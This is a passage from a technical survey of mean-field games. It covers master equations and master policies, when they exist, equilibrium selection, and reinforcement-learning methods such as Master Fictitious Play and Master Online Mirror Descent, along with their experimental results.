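with U(T, s, μ) = G(s, μ). The last sum runs over pairs of states y and z. In it, a\*(y, z) is the rate at which players in y jump to z in equilibrium, and D(y, z)U is how fast U(t, s, μ) changes when a little of the population moves from y to z.

The first two parts are an ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for one player. The last sum adds the change in a player's value caused by everyone else's movement. For example, a player in L who does nothing still becomes better off as others leave.

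Now follow U along one equilibrium flow μₜ by writing u(t, s) = U(t, s, μₜ). By the chain rule, du/dt is ∂U/∂t plus exactly that last sum, because μₜ changes only through the equilibrium jumps. The two sums cancel, and what remains is

−du/dt = F(s, μₜ) + min over a of { L(s, a) + Σ a(z) · [u(t, z) − u(t, s)] }.

This is the backward equation of the forward–backward system, and the forward equation describes how μₜ moves. The system follows the master equation along a single path through the space of distributions, called a characteristic. *Convergence, Fluctuations and Large Deviations for finite state Mean Field Games* (2017) explains that a solution of the master equation therefore yields an equilibrium for any initial time and any initial distribution.

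Cardaliaguet and colleagues use the same fact in reverse to build a solution. For each time t₀ and distribution μ₀, they solve the forward–backward system started there and set U(t₀, s, μ₀) equal to u(t₀, s). The hard part is showing that U is smooth enough to have the derivatives in the equation. They prove this for monotone games, where crowding lowers rewards, when players move continuously in a space without boundaries and each has some random noise of their own. They add that a short enough time horizon can replace monotonicity.

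Their result also covers common noise, which makes the flow random, so the crowd's path can't be known in advance. The forward–backward system becomes a pair of random equations. The master equation gains some terms, but U is still an ordinary function that gives a value for whatever distribution the noise produces.

### The master Bellman equation

Perrin and colleagues moved this idea to discrete time in 2021. They consider an infinite horizon with a discount factor γ and rewards and transitions that don't depend on time. Against a given flow, a player's value in state s at time n then depends only on s and the remaining flow.

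If only one equilibrium flow starts from each distribution, the current distribution μ determines everything that is still to come. The equilibrium value is therefore a function V(s, μ) of two things, which Perrin and colleagues call the master value function. It satisfies

V(s, μ) = max over a of [ r(s, a, μ) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, μ) · V(s′, μ′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and μ′ is the next distribution:

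μ′(s′) = Σ μ(s) · π̃(a | s, μ) · P(s′ | s, a, μ).

Here π̃(a | s, μ) is the probability that a player in state s takes action a when the distribution is μ. In occupied states, this probability can be positive only for actions that attain the maximum. In words, the value today is today's reward plus the discounted value at the next state and distribution.

The master equation looks like the Bellman equation of a single decision-maker whose state is the pair (s, μ), except that the player's action a affects s′ but not μ′. The next distribution μ′ results from what everyone does, so π̃ must both produce μ′ and be the best reply to it. There is therefore a separate small equilibrium problem for each distribution μ, and there are infinitely many distributions. Perrin and colleagues note that one earlier method solved a fixed point of this kind for every distribution at every step, which is feasible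 only with very few states.

### The master policy

A population-dependent policy takes the current population distribution as an input. From any initial distribution μ₀, such a policy π̃ generates a flow, since applying π̃(·, μ₀) gives μ₁, applying π̃(·, μ₁) gives μ₂, and so on. Along this flow, players behave as they would under the population-blind policy πₙ(s) = π̃(s, μₙ). Perrin and colleagues call π̃ a master policy if, for every μ₀, this population-blind policy and its flow form a mean-field Nash equilibrium.

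Their existence theorem states that a master policy exists if every initial distribution has an equilibrium and the equilibrium flow from each is unique. For every distribution μ, the proof picks an equilibrium policy for a population that starts there and defines π̃(s, μ) as what that policy prescribes in state s at its first step. It remains to show that a policy made entirely of these first steps produces equilibria.

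Fix μ₀, and let μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … be the equilibrium flow from it.

1. The population that uses π̃ starts at μ₀, so the two flows agree at time 0.
2. Suppose that they agree up to time n, so that the population using π̃ is now at μₙ. It takes the first step of the equilibrium picked for μₙ.
3. Two equilibria now start from μₙ. One is the equilibrium picked for μₙ, and the other is the remainder of the original equilibrium, since the part of an equilibrium from time n onwards is an equilibrium from μₙ. Because the equilibrium flow from μₙ is unique, both lead to the same next distribution, μₙ₊₁. The two flows therefore agree at time n + 1, and by induction at all times.
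4. In every occupied state at time n, π̃ prescribes an action that is best against the equilibrium flow from μₙ. By step 3, that is the flow that players will actually meet. No player ever gives anything up by following π̃, so every term in the sum that splits exploitability over time is zero.

The proof needs uniqueness only in step 3, and the policies themselves need not be unique. The policy picked for μₙ may differ from the remainder of the original one, for instance in empty states, as long as both have the same effect on the population.

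The construction fixes both defects of population-blind policies described in the previous section. It has a separate entry for each state and distribution, so the entry for a state no longer assumes a particular distribution. Empty states also cause no trouble, because when everyone is in room L, the policy can prescribe anything for room R. That entry applies only while R is empty. Once someone is in R, the distribution is different and a different entry applies.

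With a finite horizon, the proof is the same except that π̃ also needs the time as an input, because the number of periods left matters.

The two assumptions exclude some games where a master policy would be useful. Monotonicity, the usual condition for uniqueness, doesn't cover epidemics and other games where the crowd affects transitions.

### The two-room rule as a master policy

The solution of the two-room game is a master policy because its probabilities of leaving an overcrowded room, 1 − 0.6/m for L and the mirror image for R, depend on the population distribution through m. Its exploitability is therefore zero from every m, which no population-blind policy can achieve.

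The repeated version, with a discount factor of 0.9, shows more clearly why the master policy doesn't need time as an input. The rule is the same with 0.51 in place of 0.6. Players in L leave with probability 1 − 0.51/m when m is above 0.51, players in R follow the mirror image of this rule, and otherwise nobody moves. From m = 0.8, players leave L only in the first period, so a population-blind policy needs two entries, "move at time 0" and "stay at time 1". The master policy produces the same behavior without using the time, because m is 0.51 by the second period and nobody moves at that value.

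We can check the master Bellman equation by hand in this game. The crowd charge applies after the moves, so today's reward uses μ′. Once 51% of players are in L and nobody moves, a player in L loses 0.51 per period, for a discounted total of −5.1, and a player in R has a total of −4.9. At m = 0.8, a player who stays in L gets −0.51 + 0.9 × (−5.1) = −5.1, and one who moves gets −0.2 − 0.49 + 0.9 × (−4.9) = −5.1. These values must be equal if some players move and others stay.

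When 51% of the players start in L, the population-blind policy for m = 0.8 has an exploitability of about 2.3. Under the master policy everyone stays, and the exploitability is 0. Suppose an unforeseen accident in period 5 then puts 70% of the players in L. Under a population-blind policy they all stay, since its table has nobody moving after time 0. Each player in L could gain 3.8 by leaving, so the policy's exploitability in the rest of the game is 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66. The master policy moves 27% of the players in L, which brings the share there back to 51%.

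If the initial distribution is known and no unexpected event disturbs the population, the master policy has no advantage over the right population-blind policy, because the two act identically.

### When several equilibria start from the same distribution

If players prefer to be near one another, a distribution can have several equilibrium flows, and step 3 of the proof may fail. The equilibrium flow picked for μ₀ passes through μ₁, but the one picked for μ₁ may continue differently from there. The policy made of first steps then has players at μ₀ act on a prediction of the crowd's path that turns out to be wrong.

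In the two-bar game of Magnino and colleagues, for example, seven cells numbered 0 to 6 lie in a row, with bars in cells 2 and 4. In each period a player loses c₁ for moving to a neighbouring cell, loses c₂ times the distance to the nearer bar, and gains α times the share of the population in the same cell. They report that when α is much larger than c₂ and c₂ is much larger than c₁, the game has exactly two stationary equilibria, one with everyone in cell 2 and one with everyone in cell 4.

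That count looks too low if players always move exactly where they choose. With the experiment's weights (α = 60, c₂ = 15, c₁ = 0.5), each player in a crowd in cell 3, between the bars, earns 60 − 15 = 45 per period. A player who left for an empty bar would earn nothing, so that crowd is also a stationary equilibrium. The reward for being with others is large enough to keep a crowd together almost anywhere.

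A weaker taste for company makes the bars matter. Take α = 10, keep the other weights, let players move without error, and set γ to 0.9. Two of the equilibria are:

- From everyone in cell 3, the crowd goes left to the bar in cell 2 and stays there. A player who goes with it gets −5.5 in the first period and 10 in every later one. Nobody gains by going elsewhere, because an empty bar is worth 0.
- From everyone in cell 2, the crowd walks through cell 3 to the other bar and stays there. This is a pointless walk, but a player who refuses to join it sits alone in cell 2 earning 0, while the others soon earn 10 per period again.

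A policy built from the first steps of these two equilibria sends everyone in cell 3 left to cell 2 and everyone in cell 2 right to cell 3, toward the other bar. The crowd moves back and forth between the two cells forever and never settles at either bar.

A player who follows the combined policy gets −5.5 and 9.5 in alternate periods, for a discounted total of about 16.1. A player who goes to cell 2 and stays there gets 10 when the crowd is in and 0 when it's out, for a total of about 41.9. So the combined policy has an exploitability of 25.8, even though each half comes from an exact equilibrium.

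This case is easy to repair by picking the equilibrium for cell 2 in which everybody stays. The two choices are then consistent, and from cell 3 the crowd goes to the left bar and remains there. In general, the induction needs only consistent choices, meaning that whenever the equilibrium picked for μ passes through μ′, the one picked for μ′ produces the same flow from there on. Uniqueness guarantees consistency because there is only one equilibrium to pick for each distribution, but it isn't necessary.

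Consistency is sometimes automatic even when there are several equilibria. Guo and Laurière describe a herd of animals that are safest together. At the start, each animal can go directly to any of several places, the best of which are equally good. If all the others go to one of the best places and stay there, each animal does best to join them, wherever the herd started. If places 1 and 2 are both among the best, "go to place 1" and "go to place 2" are therefore both equilibrium policies from every initial distribution. Each best place gives a master policy that doesn't depend on where the crowd is.

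### Two states and three equilibria

Cecchin and colleagues solve a game of this kind completely. Players are in state 1 or state −1 from time 0 to time T. Switching at rate a has a cost of a²/2 per unit of time. The only other cost is −s · m at time T for a player in state s, where m is the share of players in state 1 minus the share in state −1. Players therefore gain by ending in the majority state, and gain more the larger the majority is.

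Let m₀ be the difference in shares at the start and M the difference at the end. An equilibrium corresponds to a solution of

T²M³ + T(2 − T)M|M| + (1 − 2T)M = m₀.

For small T there is one solution. Once T exceeds a threshold, which lies between ½ and 2 and depends on m₀, there are three. At T = 2 the equation simplifies to 4M³ − 3M = m₀. If 75% of the players start in state 1, then m₀ is 0.5, and the three equilibria are these (a negative cost is a gain):

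| Share in state 1 at the end | Difference M | Cost if starting in state 1 | Cost if starting in state −1 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.94 | −0.94 | −0.29 | −0.78 |
| 41% | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| 12% | −0.77 | −0.16 | −0.77 | −0.31 |

In the first equilibrium, the minority joins the majority. In the other two, the majority dissolves because everyone expects it to.

Three equilibrium paths leave the same point, each with its own value, so no smooth function U can agree with all of them. Cecchin and colleagues show that the master equation for this game is a conservation law, the type of equation that describes shock waves in a gas or a traffic jam. Its solution is smooth when little time is left, but it has a jump at the even split, m = 0, when the time left exceeds ½.

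Equations of this type can have many solutions with jumps, and an extra condition, called the entropy condition, selects one. In this game the entropy solution corresponds to the equilibrium in which m never changes sign, so whichever state has the majority keeps it. The solution jumps where the players are evenly split between the two states. With 2 units of time left and slightly more than half of the players in state 1, players in state −1 switch at a rate of about 0.63 and the others stay. With slightly less than half in state 1, the players in state 1 switch instead.

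This rule is a master policy, although the master equation has no smooth solution. If m never changes sign along a path, it never changes sign along any later part of that path, so the choices are consistent. At an exactly even split, the rule can have nobody move, which is also an equilibrium. Because the rule jumps at m = 0, a small error in measuring the crowd near that point can send players in the wrong direction.

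### Which equilibrium?

Cecchin and colleagues also give a reason to prefer this equilibrium. Their game has only one symmetric equilibrium when the number of players is finite, and in it a player who is with the majority never switches. As the number of players grows, this equilibrium approaches the mean-field equilibrium that keeps the original majority, unless the players start evenly split. The other two mean-field equilibria don't appear in the limit.

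Another approach adds common noise. In work that Cecchin and colleagues describe, François Delarue and Rinel Foguen Tchuendom studied games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs that have several equilibria, and found that common noise makes the equilibrium unique. As the noise shrinks to zero, the entropy solution again determines which equilibria remain. Their starting distribution was exactly at the entropy solution's jump, where two equilibria remain with equal probability.

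Neither method is designed to find the equilibrium that is best for the players. The selected equilibrium in the table above has the lowest average cost, but in Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's games the lowest-cost equilibrium is not among those selected.

An algorithm selects an equilibrium too, usually through its starting guess. Guo and Laurière ran their optimisation method on the herd game with three equally good places, starting each run near one of the three equilibria. Between 65% and 75% of the 20 runs ended closest to the equilibrium they started near at the smallest starting distance tried, but only 25% to 45% did at the largest. Computing a separate equilibrium for each of many initial distributions and then combining the first steps could therefore produce an inconsistent mixture like the one in the two-bar game, even if every run worked correctly.

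### A game with no master policy

Careful selection doesn't always help, because some games have no consistent choice. Take the two rooms again, but with a penalty of 0.2 for moving and no penalty for crowding. After the moves, a share m of the players is in L. Everyone then votes A or B. Voting A gives a payoff of ½ − m, and voting B gives 0. Finally, each player in L receives 2v − 1, where v is the share that voted A, and each player in R receives 0.

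If m is below ½, everyone votes A and being in L is worth 1. If m is above ½, everyone votes B and being in L is worth −1. At exactly ½, players don't care how they vote, and v can be anything.

Suppose everyone starts in L. If more than half stayed, L would be worth −1 and everyone would have left. If fewer than half stayed, L would be worth 1 and nobody would have left. So exactly half must leave. Players must then be indifferent between staying and moving, which requires 2v − 1 = −0.2, so 40% of the population must vote A.

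If everyone starts in R, exactly half must move to L. To make the trip worth its cost, L must be worth 0.2, so 60% must vote A.

When the voting starts, both populations have half of their players in each room. A population-dependent policy takes the state, the time and the current distribution as inputs. These are the same in both cases, so the policy has to produce the same share of votes for A, which can't be both 40% and 60%. Every starting distribution in this game has an equilibrium, but no single policy is an equilibrium from all of them.

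The theorem of Perrin and colleagues doesn't apply, because the even split has many equilibrium continuations. The example still has continuous rewards and finitely many states and actions, so the conditions that guarantee an equilibrium from every start don't guarantee a master policy. The right votes depend on where the population came from, and a master policy has no memory of that. A policy that also took μ₀ as an input would be an equilibrium from both starts.

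Approximate master policies do exist in this game. Suppose that when everyone starts in L, slightly fewer than half leave, so that 50.5% remain, and 40% vote A at that split. When everyone starts in R, 49.5% end up in L, and 60% vote A at that split. The two populations now have different distributions when the voting starts, so one policy can prescribe different votes for them. Some voters pick the worse option, but each of them loses only 0.005 by doing so. Similar choices for the other starting distributions keep the exploitability below 0.003 everywhere. Splits closer to one half would make it as small as we like.

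### Keeping every equilibrium value

*Set Values for Mean Field Games* (Iseri and Zhang, 2021) avoids choosing among equilibria by studying the set of all equilibrium values for each state and distribution, called the set value. For the two-state game with T = 2 and 75% of players in state 1, the candidates for this set are the three pairs of costs in the table. When the equilibrium is unique, the set has one member, which solves the master equation.

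Their central result is that the set value obeys a dynamic programming principle, a counterpart of the Bellman equation for sets. Roughly, to find the equilibrium values at μ, one may attach to the coming periods any continuation from the set at the distribution where those periods end. The voting game shows why this can work where a single function can't. At an even split, the extra value of being in L can be anything between −1 and 1. A population that started in L uses −0.2 and one that started in R uses 0.2, and neither has to agree with the other. (The game only illustrates the idea, since Iseri and Zhang's discrete theorem assumes that every transition has positive probability and the moves here are certain.)

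They define the set using approximate equilibria, explaining that the set of exact equilibrium values is extremely sensitive to small changes in the game. The voting game suggests the same caution about exact master policies. They also allow only policies that vary continuously with the distribution, arguing that players always observe the crowd with some error and that neural networks produce continuous policies anyway. This restriction excludes some equilibria.

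The size of the set also generally depends on whether players may condition on their own past states or only on their current one. If they may also randomise, the set is the same in both cases.

The set value describes the possible outcomes but doesn't specify which equilibrium a population should play. Iseri and Zhang left the choice of a value from the set to later research, and in 2026 Guo and Laurière still listed equilibrium selection as an open problem in the field.

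## Learning policies that observe the population, 2021 to 2026

Proving that a master policy exists doesn't produce one. A population-dependent policy needs an entry for every combination of state and distribution, so a table soon becomes too large to use. With 32 states, rounding every share to a multiple of one tenth still leaves 1.1 billion distributions. Since 2021, researchers have instead trained neural networks that take a player's state and the population distribution as inputs. A network trained from a few initial distributions may also work from others, but no theorem guarantees this, so the evidence comes from experiments.

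### Master Fictitious Play

In 2021, Perrin and colleagues introduced Master Fictitious Play, the first such method based on reinforcement learning. It uses a finite training set of initial distributions and keeps a separate averaged flow for each. Round k has three steps.

1. Train a single population-dependent policy to earn as much as possible against the averaged flows. A player who starts from μ₀ faces the averaged flow that belongs to μ₀, and the policy maximises the mean reward over the training set.
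2. Compute the flow that this policy generates from each training distribution.
3. Add each new flow to the average for its own initial distribution, with a weight of 1/k.

The table shows the method applied to the two-room game with two training distributions, m = 1 and m = 0.8. All players stay put in the first round and whenever they are indifferent.

| Round | Policy in L if m = 1 | Averaged share in L, from m = 1 | Policy in L if m = 0.8 | Averaged share in L, from m = 0.8 |
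|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | stay | 0.8 |
| 2 | move | 0.5 | move | 0.4 |
| 3 | stay | 0.67 | stay | 0.53 |
| 4 | move | 0.5 | stay | 0.6 |
| 5 | stay | 0.6 | stay | 0.64 |

Each policy is deterministic, but two of the first five move players out of L when m is 1, and one of the first four does so when m is 0.8. These fractions equal the equilibrium probabilities, 0.4 and 0.25. The two columns can differ because the policies observe m. The averages don't match the equilibrium in the same round (the average from m = 0.8 overshoots 0.25 in round 5), but each later round shifts them less.

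The method returns the policies from every round. Each player draws one at random at the start and keeps it, while reacting to the distribution of the whole population. The mixture is not quite a master policy as defined, because average behaviour in a given state depends on μ₀ and the time as well as on the current distribution. For example, the players in that state may mostly be following policy 3 because it led them there earlier.

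For the first step, which is the difficult one, Perrin and colleagues use a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action from sampled experience. Its inputs are the player's state s and the current distribution μ. In each training episode, the algorithm picks a training distribution, draws a starting state from it and lets a player move while the crowd follows the corresponding averaged flow. It stores every transition, including the distributions before and after it, and trains the network on random batches of stored transitions.

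Every round uses every training distribution. Finishing all the rounds for one distribution before starting the next would risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Perrin and colleagues prove that, in a continuous-time version of the method, the averaged policy's mean exploitability over the training set falls at least as fast as 1/t. The result requires the same conditions as the earlier one for a single initial distribution, and both games in their experiments satisfy them.

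The proof reuses the earlier one. For each training distribution, the exploitability E obeys dE/dt ≤ −E/t, so the average over training distributions also shrinks like 1/t. But the proof gives every training distribution its own exact best response, so in effect it covers several separate runs of ordinary fictitious play. A master policy is useful, and hard to learn, because one neural network has to work for all the training distributions and for new ones. The proof doesn't cover the network's errors or any distribution outside the training set.

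### Tests on unseen distributions

Perrin and colleagues compared the learned policy with three kinds of population-blind policy and with a random one.

- A specialised policy is an equilibrium for one initial distribution, computed with backward induction.
- The mixture-reward policy is the best policy for a single player whose reward is the average of the rewards along the equilibrium flows from all the training distributions.
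- The unconditioned policy comes from Master Fictitious Play itself, with zeros in place of the distribution input.

The last two were trained on the same range of initial distributions as the master policy, so they test whether varied training is enough on its own. It isn't enough in the two-room game, because a policy that doesn't observe the population has to compromise between different starts. If trained equally on m = 1 and m = 0.8, such a policy would move players out of L with a probability of about 0.34 and remain exploitable from both starts.

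The mixture-reward policy has a different fault, which is that it is a best response to an average of equilibrium crowds but not to the crowd that forms when everyone follows it. The equilibrium flows starting from m = 1 and m = 0 end with 60% and 40% of the players in L, so the two rooms are equally crowded on average and the best policy against that average is to stay. If everyone stays when m is 1, the exploitability is 0.8.

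The first experiment used a line of 32 states. Players could step left, step right or stay, and they always moved as intended. The reward was −log μ(s), minus a small penalty of 1/32 for a step, so players wanted to spread out. The training set had four Gaussian distributions with the same width and different centres, which together covered the line. The test set contained Gaussians of various widths centred between the training ones, and random distributions made by drawing an independent random number between 0 and 1 for each state and rescaling the total to 1.

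The master policy still performed well on the test distributions. Perrin and colleagues measured its performance by exploitability and by the Wasserstein distance to the equilibrium flow, averaged over time. They present both as matrices of logarithms, which make the ranking of the policies clearer than the size of the errors. The training set had only four members, but the network saw many more distributions because each training flow passes through a new one at every step. These are still a tiny sample of all possible distributions, and they all come from populations that start in a single clump and spread out.

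The random policy also did well on the random initial distributions, and so did specialised policies computed for other random distributions. Perrin and colleagues think that this is specific to the game, where any policy with enough randomness does well. A calculation supports this, because random movement quickly evens out a crowd that is already nearly even. In a random distribution, the share in each state typically differs from the average by about 58%. If each player steps left, steps right or stays with equal probability, the new share in a state is the mean of three neighbouring shares, and the typical difference falls to about 33% after one step. From a clump at one end, the same policy is very slow, since a random walker needs about 380 steps to get 16 states away, while a player who keeps moving in one direction needs 16. Random initial distributions are therefore an easy test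 in this game, and the Gaussian ones are a better test of generalisation.

The second experiment used a beach on a 16 × 16 grid, with a bar in the centre, walls at the edges, and the same penalties for crowding and movement. The training distributions were again Gaussian. The master policy outperformed the random, mixture-reward and unconditioned policies. It also outperformed the specialised policies when they started from distributions other than their own. A specialised policy is exact from its own initial distribution, so it can't be beaten there. The comparison with the unconditioned policy is the most informative, because the two differ only in whether the network takes the population distribution as input.

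### Master Online Mirror Descent

Master Fictitious Play needs a lot of computation and memory because it has to learn a full best response in every round and store every past network for players to draw from. Its updates also shrink over the rounds. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposed an alternative in 2024, and *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) extended it to shared shocks.

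Online mirror descent never computes a best response. In round k it only finds the value Qₖ(s, a) of taking each action and then continuing with the current policy while the crowd does the same. The next policy is the softmax of the summed values, as before:

πₖ(a | s) is proportional to exp( [Q₀(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)] / τ ),

where the temperature τ controls how quickly the policy changes.

The sum lets the method reach an equilibrium in which players randomise. In the two-room game from m = 1, staying and moving are equally good at the equilibrium, where players move with probability 0.4. A softmax of the latest values alone would make the two equally likely there, and with τ = 1 it settles at a moving probability of 0.467. With the sum, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.450, 0.426, 0.413 and 0.407 and approaches 0.4. The accumulated advantage of staying levels off at log 1.5, which gives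 a 60:40 split.

With a table, adding up the values is easy. With neural networks it would mean storing every past network and running all of them for each decision. Wu and colleagues avoid this with the Munchausen trick, which comes from single-agent reinforcement learning. The previous policy already contains the old sum, since

τ · log πₖ₋₁(a | s) = Q₀(s, a) + … + Qₖ₋₁(s, a) − c,

where c is the same for every action. A softmax ignores constants, so applying it to Qₖ + τ · log πₖ₋₁ gives the same policy as applying it to the whole sum. A single new network can therefore learn this combined quantity, Q̃ₖ. Writing z for the time, the player's state and the distribution together, its training target is

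r + τ · log πₖ₋₁(a | z) + γ · Σ πₖ(a′ | z′) · [ Q̃ₖ(z′, a′) − τ · log πₖ₋₁(a′ | z′) ],

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. The target adds the bonus for the present action and removes it from the next value, so that it doesn't accumulate along the path. An earlier deep version of online mirror descent, for population-blind policies, used πₖ₋₁ in place of πₖ in the sum. Wu and colleagues use the policy that is currently learning, because the older choice trains the network on one policy's behaviour while it evaluates another's.

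The replay buffer, which stores past transitions for the training batches, also counters catastrophic forgetting by mixing transitions from all the initial distributions. When Wu and colleagues made the buffer too small, the network forgot some of the distributions and performed poorly. They empty the buffer at the start of every round because the previous policy already summarises the earlier rounds. The network also takes the current time as an input because the horizon is finite.

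### How exploitable the learned policies are

Wu and colleagues trained on five initial distributions and tested on five others, mostly on an 11 × 11 grid with 30 time steps. When all players started from one fixed distribution, every method did well in the exploration games, where players only try to avoid one another. With several initial distributions, the population-blind methods failed to converge. The table gives the exploitability on the test distributions after 200 rounds of training.

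| Game | Fictitious play, population-blind | Earlier deep mirror descent, population-blind | Wu and colleagues' method without the distribution input | Master Fictitious Play | Master Online Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration 1 | 135.32 | 175.91 | 163.42 | 84.76 | 78.2 |
| Exploration 2 | 146.45 | 166.84 | 159.67 | 72.66 | 60.0 |
| Beach bar | 83.24 | 80.81 | 61.71 | 40.12 | 22.05 |
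| Linear-quadratic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.78 | 8.20 |

One exploration game takes place in a single room and the other in four connected rooms. The single room is numbered first in the text but second in the figure captions, so it isn't certain which of the first two rows is for which game.

In the first three games, both master policies beat every population-blind method. The methods in the third and last columns of numbers differ only in whether the policy observes the crowd, and observing it lowers exploitability by 52%, 62% and 64%. The reduction is largest on the beach, although Wu and colleagues expected the initial distribution to matter little there because the bar attracts players wherever they start. Master Online Mirror Descent also beats Master Fictitious Play, by 45% on the beach but only by 8% in the first exploration game.

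The learned master policies react to the population, but none reaches zero exploitability, and a single player who knew the population flow could still do far better. In the exploration games the reward is −log μ(s) per step, minus a little for moving, so an exploitability of 78.2 over 30 steps is a gain of about 2.6 per step. A player would gain that much by always standing in cells about 13 times emptier than those the policy chooses. For comparison, each player in a crowd spread evenly over 121 cells earns 4.8 per step.

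All the algorithms did worse on the test distributions than on the training ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting and too little training data. They repeated the exploration experiments with 30 initial distributions, including Gaussians, single points and random sets of points. The earlier network, with two layers of 64 units, no longer converged, so they used 256 units per layer. They also computed the best responses by dynamic programming instead of learning them, which removes the downward bias in the exploitability estimates. Master Online Mirror Descent still had lower exploitability than Master Fictitious Play in both training and testing.

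Another test added players in the middle of the game. The crowd still spread out evenly when 200 newcomers joined a population of 500, but not when 2,500 joined. The newcomers may have had too little time left, but Wu and colleagues also point out that the network had been trained only on populations spreading out from one area, not on a large group appearing in a crowd that had already dispersed.

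### Where observing the population didn't help

The ranking reverses in the linear-quadratic game. Players move along a line, with one penalty proportional to the square of each move and another that grows with their distance from the population's average position. All three population-blind methods score 0, while the master policies score 8.20 and 22.78.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving is small compared with the reward for being together, so a population-blind policy can send everyone to the same spot from any start. This resembles the herd game, where "go to place 1" is an equilibrium policy from every initial distribution. The explanation is probably incomplete. If players could make moves of any size, their equilibrium moves toward the average position would cancel out, and the crowd would gather around its initial average. A fixed meeting place would then be right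 only for initial distributions whose average is that place. The players in the experiment move in whole steps, which may make following the others to a fixed place good enough, or the test distributions may have had similar averages.

In either case the right policy hardly depended on the population distribution. A network that receives the distribution then has to learn to ignore 99 or so inputs that vary with the initial distribution, which a population-blind network never receives. In an easy game, the softmax also keeps the policy from moving straight to the answer. It would be sensible to train a population-blind policy first and check its exploitability from several initial distributions, because that is enough for some games.

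### What a policy should observe

The obvious input is the histogram, a list of the share of players in each state. Perrin and colleagues found that this worked on the line, but on the 16 × 16 grid the network didn't learn a good policy. A list of 256 numbers doesn't show which cells are neighbours, so they treated the histogram and the player's own position as images and passed them through a convolutional network, which detects local patterns. Wu and colleagues used plain lists on their smaller grid without trouble, though they expect that convolutional networks could improve the results.

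An image helps only if the states have a geometry. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) look for a smaller summary instead in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*. In many games, players react to a few totals rather than the whole distribution. For example, a driver's delay depends on how many cars are on each road, whatever their origins and destinations.

Their test is a one-step routing game with five origins, five destinations and two layers of four nodes in between. Each of the 25 origin–destination pairs has 16 routes, so the full distribution has 400 entries. But the delays depend only on the load on each of the network's 56 links, and the learner isn't given this structure. It has to predict rewards for new populations from logged examples, each with one player's route and reward and a sample of K other players' routes.

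Makkar and colleagues gave the same prediction network different kinds of information about the population. One version received the 400-entry histogram of the sample. Another encoded each route as a list of its parts (origin, destination and middle link) and averaged the lists. A third passed each sampled route through a small trainable network and then averaged the outputs, which lets it learn the link loads.

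Encoding each player's whole route before averaging can preserve the combinations of origin and node that are lost when the parts are averaged separately. Suppose half of the players start at origin 1 and half at origin 2, and half go through node A and half through node B. These shares are the same whether the players from origin 1 all use A or all use B, but the loads on the first links differ.

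With 200,000 examples and K = 1,024, the learned summary gave better predictions than the averaged parts, and policies with a smaller exploitability. It came close to versions that received the true link loads. On average it also beat the full histogram, although the histogram contains all the information in the summary. Makkar and colleagues explain that a network with limited size and training has to learn the link structure from 400 noisy numbers, and that a different design or more training could change the result. With K = 1, encoding first has no advantage because there is nothing to average. The experiment shows that a good summary makes rewards easier to predict, but its policies are still population-blind, so it doesn't test players who react to a changing crowd.

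### Why today's summary may not be enough

A summary of the population that determines current rewards may not determine the value of an action. Makkar and colleagues prove this with a two-step game in which everyone starts in the same state and goes left or right. The population doesn't affect rewards at the first step, so the summary there is always 0. At the second step, each player on the left earns a reward equal to the share of the population on the left, and players on the right earn nothing. Going left is therefore worth 1 if everyone else goes left and 0 if everyone else goes right, even though the state, action and summary are the same in both cases.

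Here even the full distribution would not help, because everyone starts in the same place in both cases. The cases differ in what the population does next, and both are equilibria. If each distribution had only one equilibrium flow, the full distribution would determine the future, as in the proof that a master policy exists. A summary of the distribution might still leave out information that drivers need. For example, two distributions of cars can put the same load on a bridge now while one of them has a thousand cars about to reach it, and a driver deciding whether to head for the bridge needs to know about those cars.

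The same difficulty affects training. A population-dependent value Q(s, μ, a) is well defined once the population plays an equilibrium that μ determines. In the early rounds of Master Fictitious Play, the averaged flows are not equilibrium flows, and two of them may pass through similar distributions and then diverge. The network then has to output one value where there are two correct ones, which may account for part of the remaining exploitability. Makkar and colleagues avoid the problem by making the value depend on the whole future sequence of summaries, which makes the input much larger.

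### Prices, averages and memory

People rarely see the whole population distribution. In economic models, for example, households know interest rates and wages but not how wealth is distributed. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) introduces RSPG, an algorithm that trains policies for such players, using a recurrent neural network to remember the shared observations. RSPG computes the population flow exactly from the known rules for individual transitions and samples only the common noise. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that RSPG had the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in each of its three test games and was about ten times faster than standard reinforcement-learning baselines. One of the games was a version of the Krusell–Smith model, in which households save in the face of economy-wide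 booms and slumps, and the players saw only prices.

Memory can replace some of the missing information. If the crowd's average position is 40, a player can't tell whether a shock is pushing the crowd up or down, but a series of readings such as 46, 43, 40 shows that the push is downward. Rawat tested this in a linear-quadratic game with 99 positions, where players observe only their own position and the population's average, not the direction of the shock. Over ten training runs, mean exploitability was 60.37 (standard error 4.11) for the policy with memory and 86.64 (standard error 16.29) for the memoryless one.

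The difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it's weak evidence. Rawat also notes that the experiment doesn't isolate memory as the cause, and that the memoryless method did best at the highest learning rate tried, so a wider search might improve it. The policy with memory had the lower average reward, −1186.9 against −1021.3, but this isn't a contradiction, because the two policies create different crowds.

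### Common noise and model uncertainty

*Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient* states that policies need to depend on the distribution only when there is common noise. This is correct if players know μ₀, because without common noise they can then predict how the distribution evolves.

Suppose that the two-room game always starts with 90% of the players in L, and that a shared shock then puts either 100% or 80% there, with equal probability, before anyone decides. If everyone leaves L with a probability of about 0.34, as under the unconditioned policy, no player who can't see the result of the shock can gain by deviating. Even though everyone knows μ₀, a player who could also see the crowd would gain 0.077 on average when the shock puts 100% in L and 0.040 when it puts 80% there, or about 0.06 overall.

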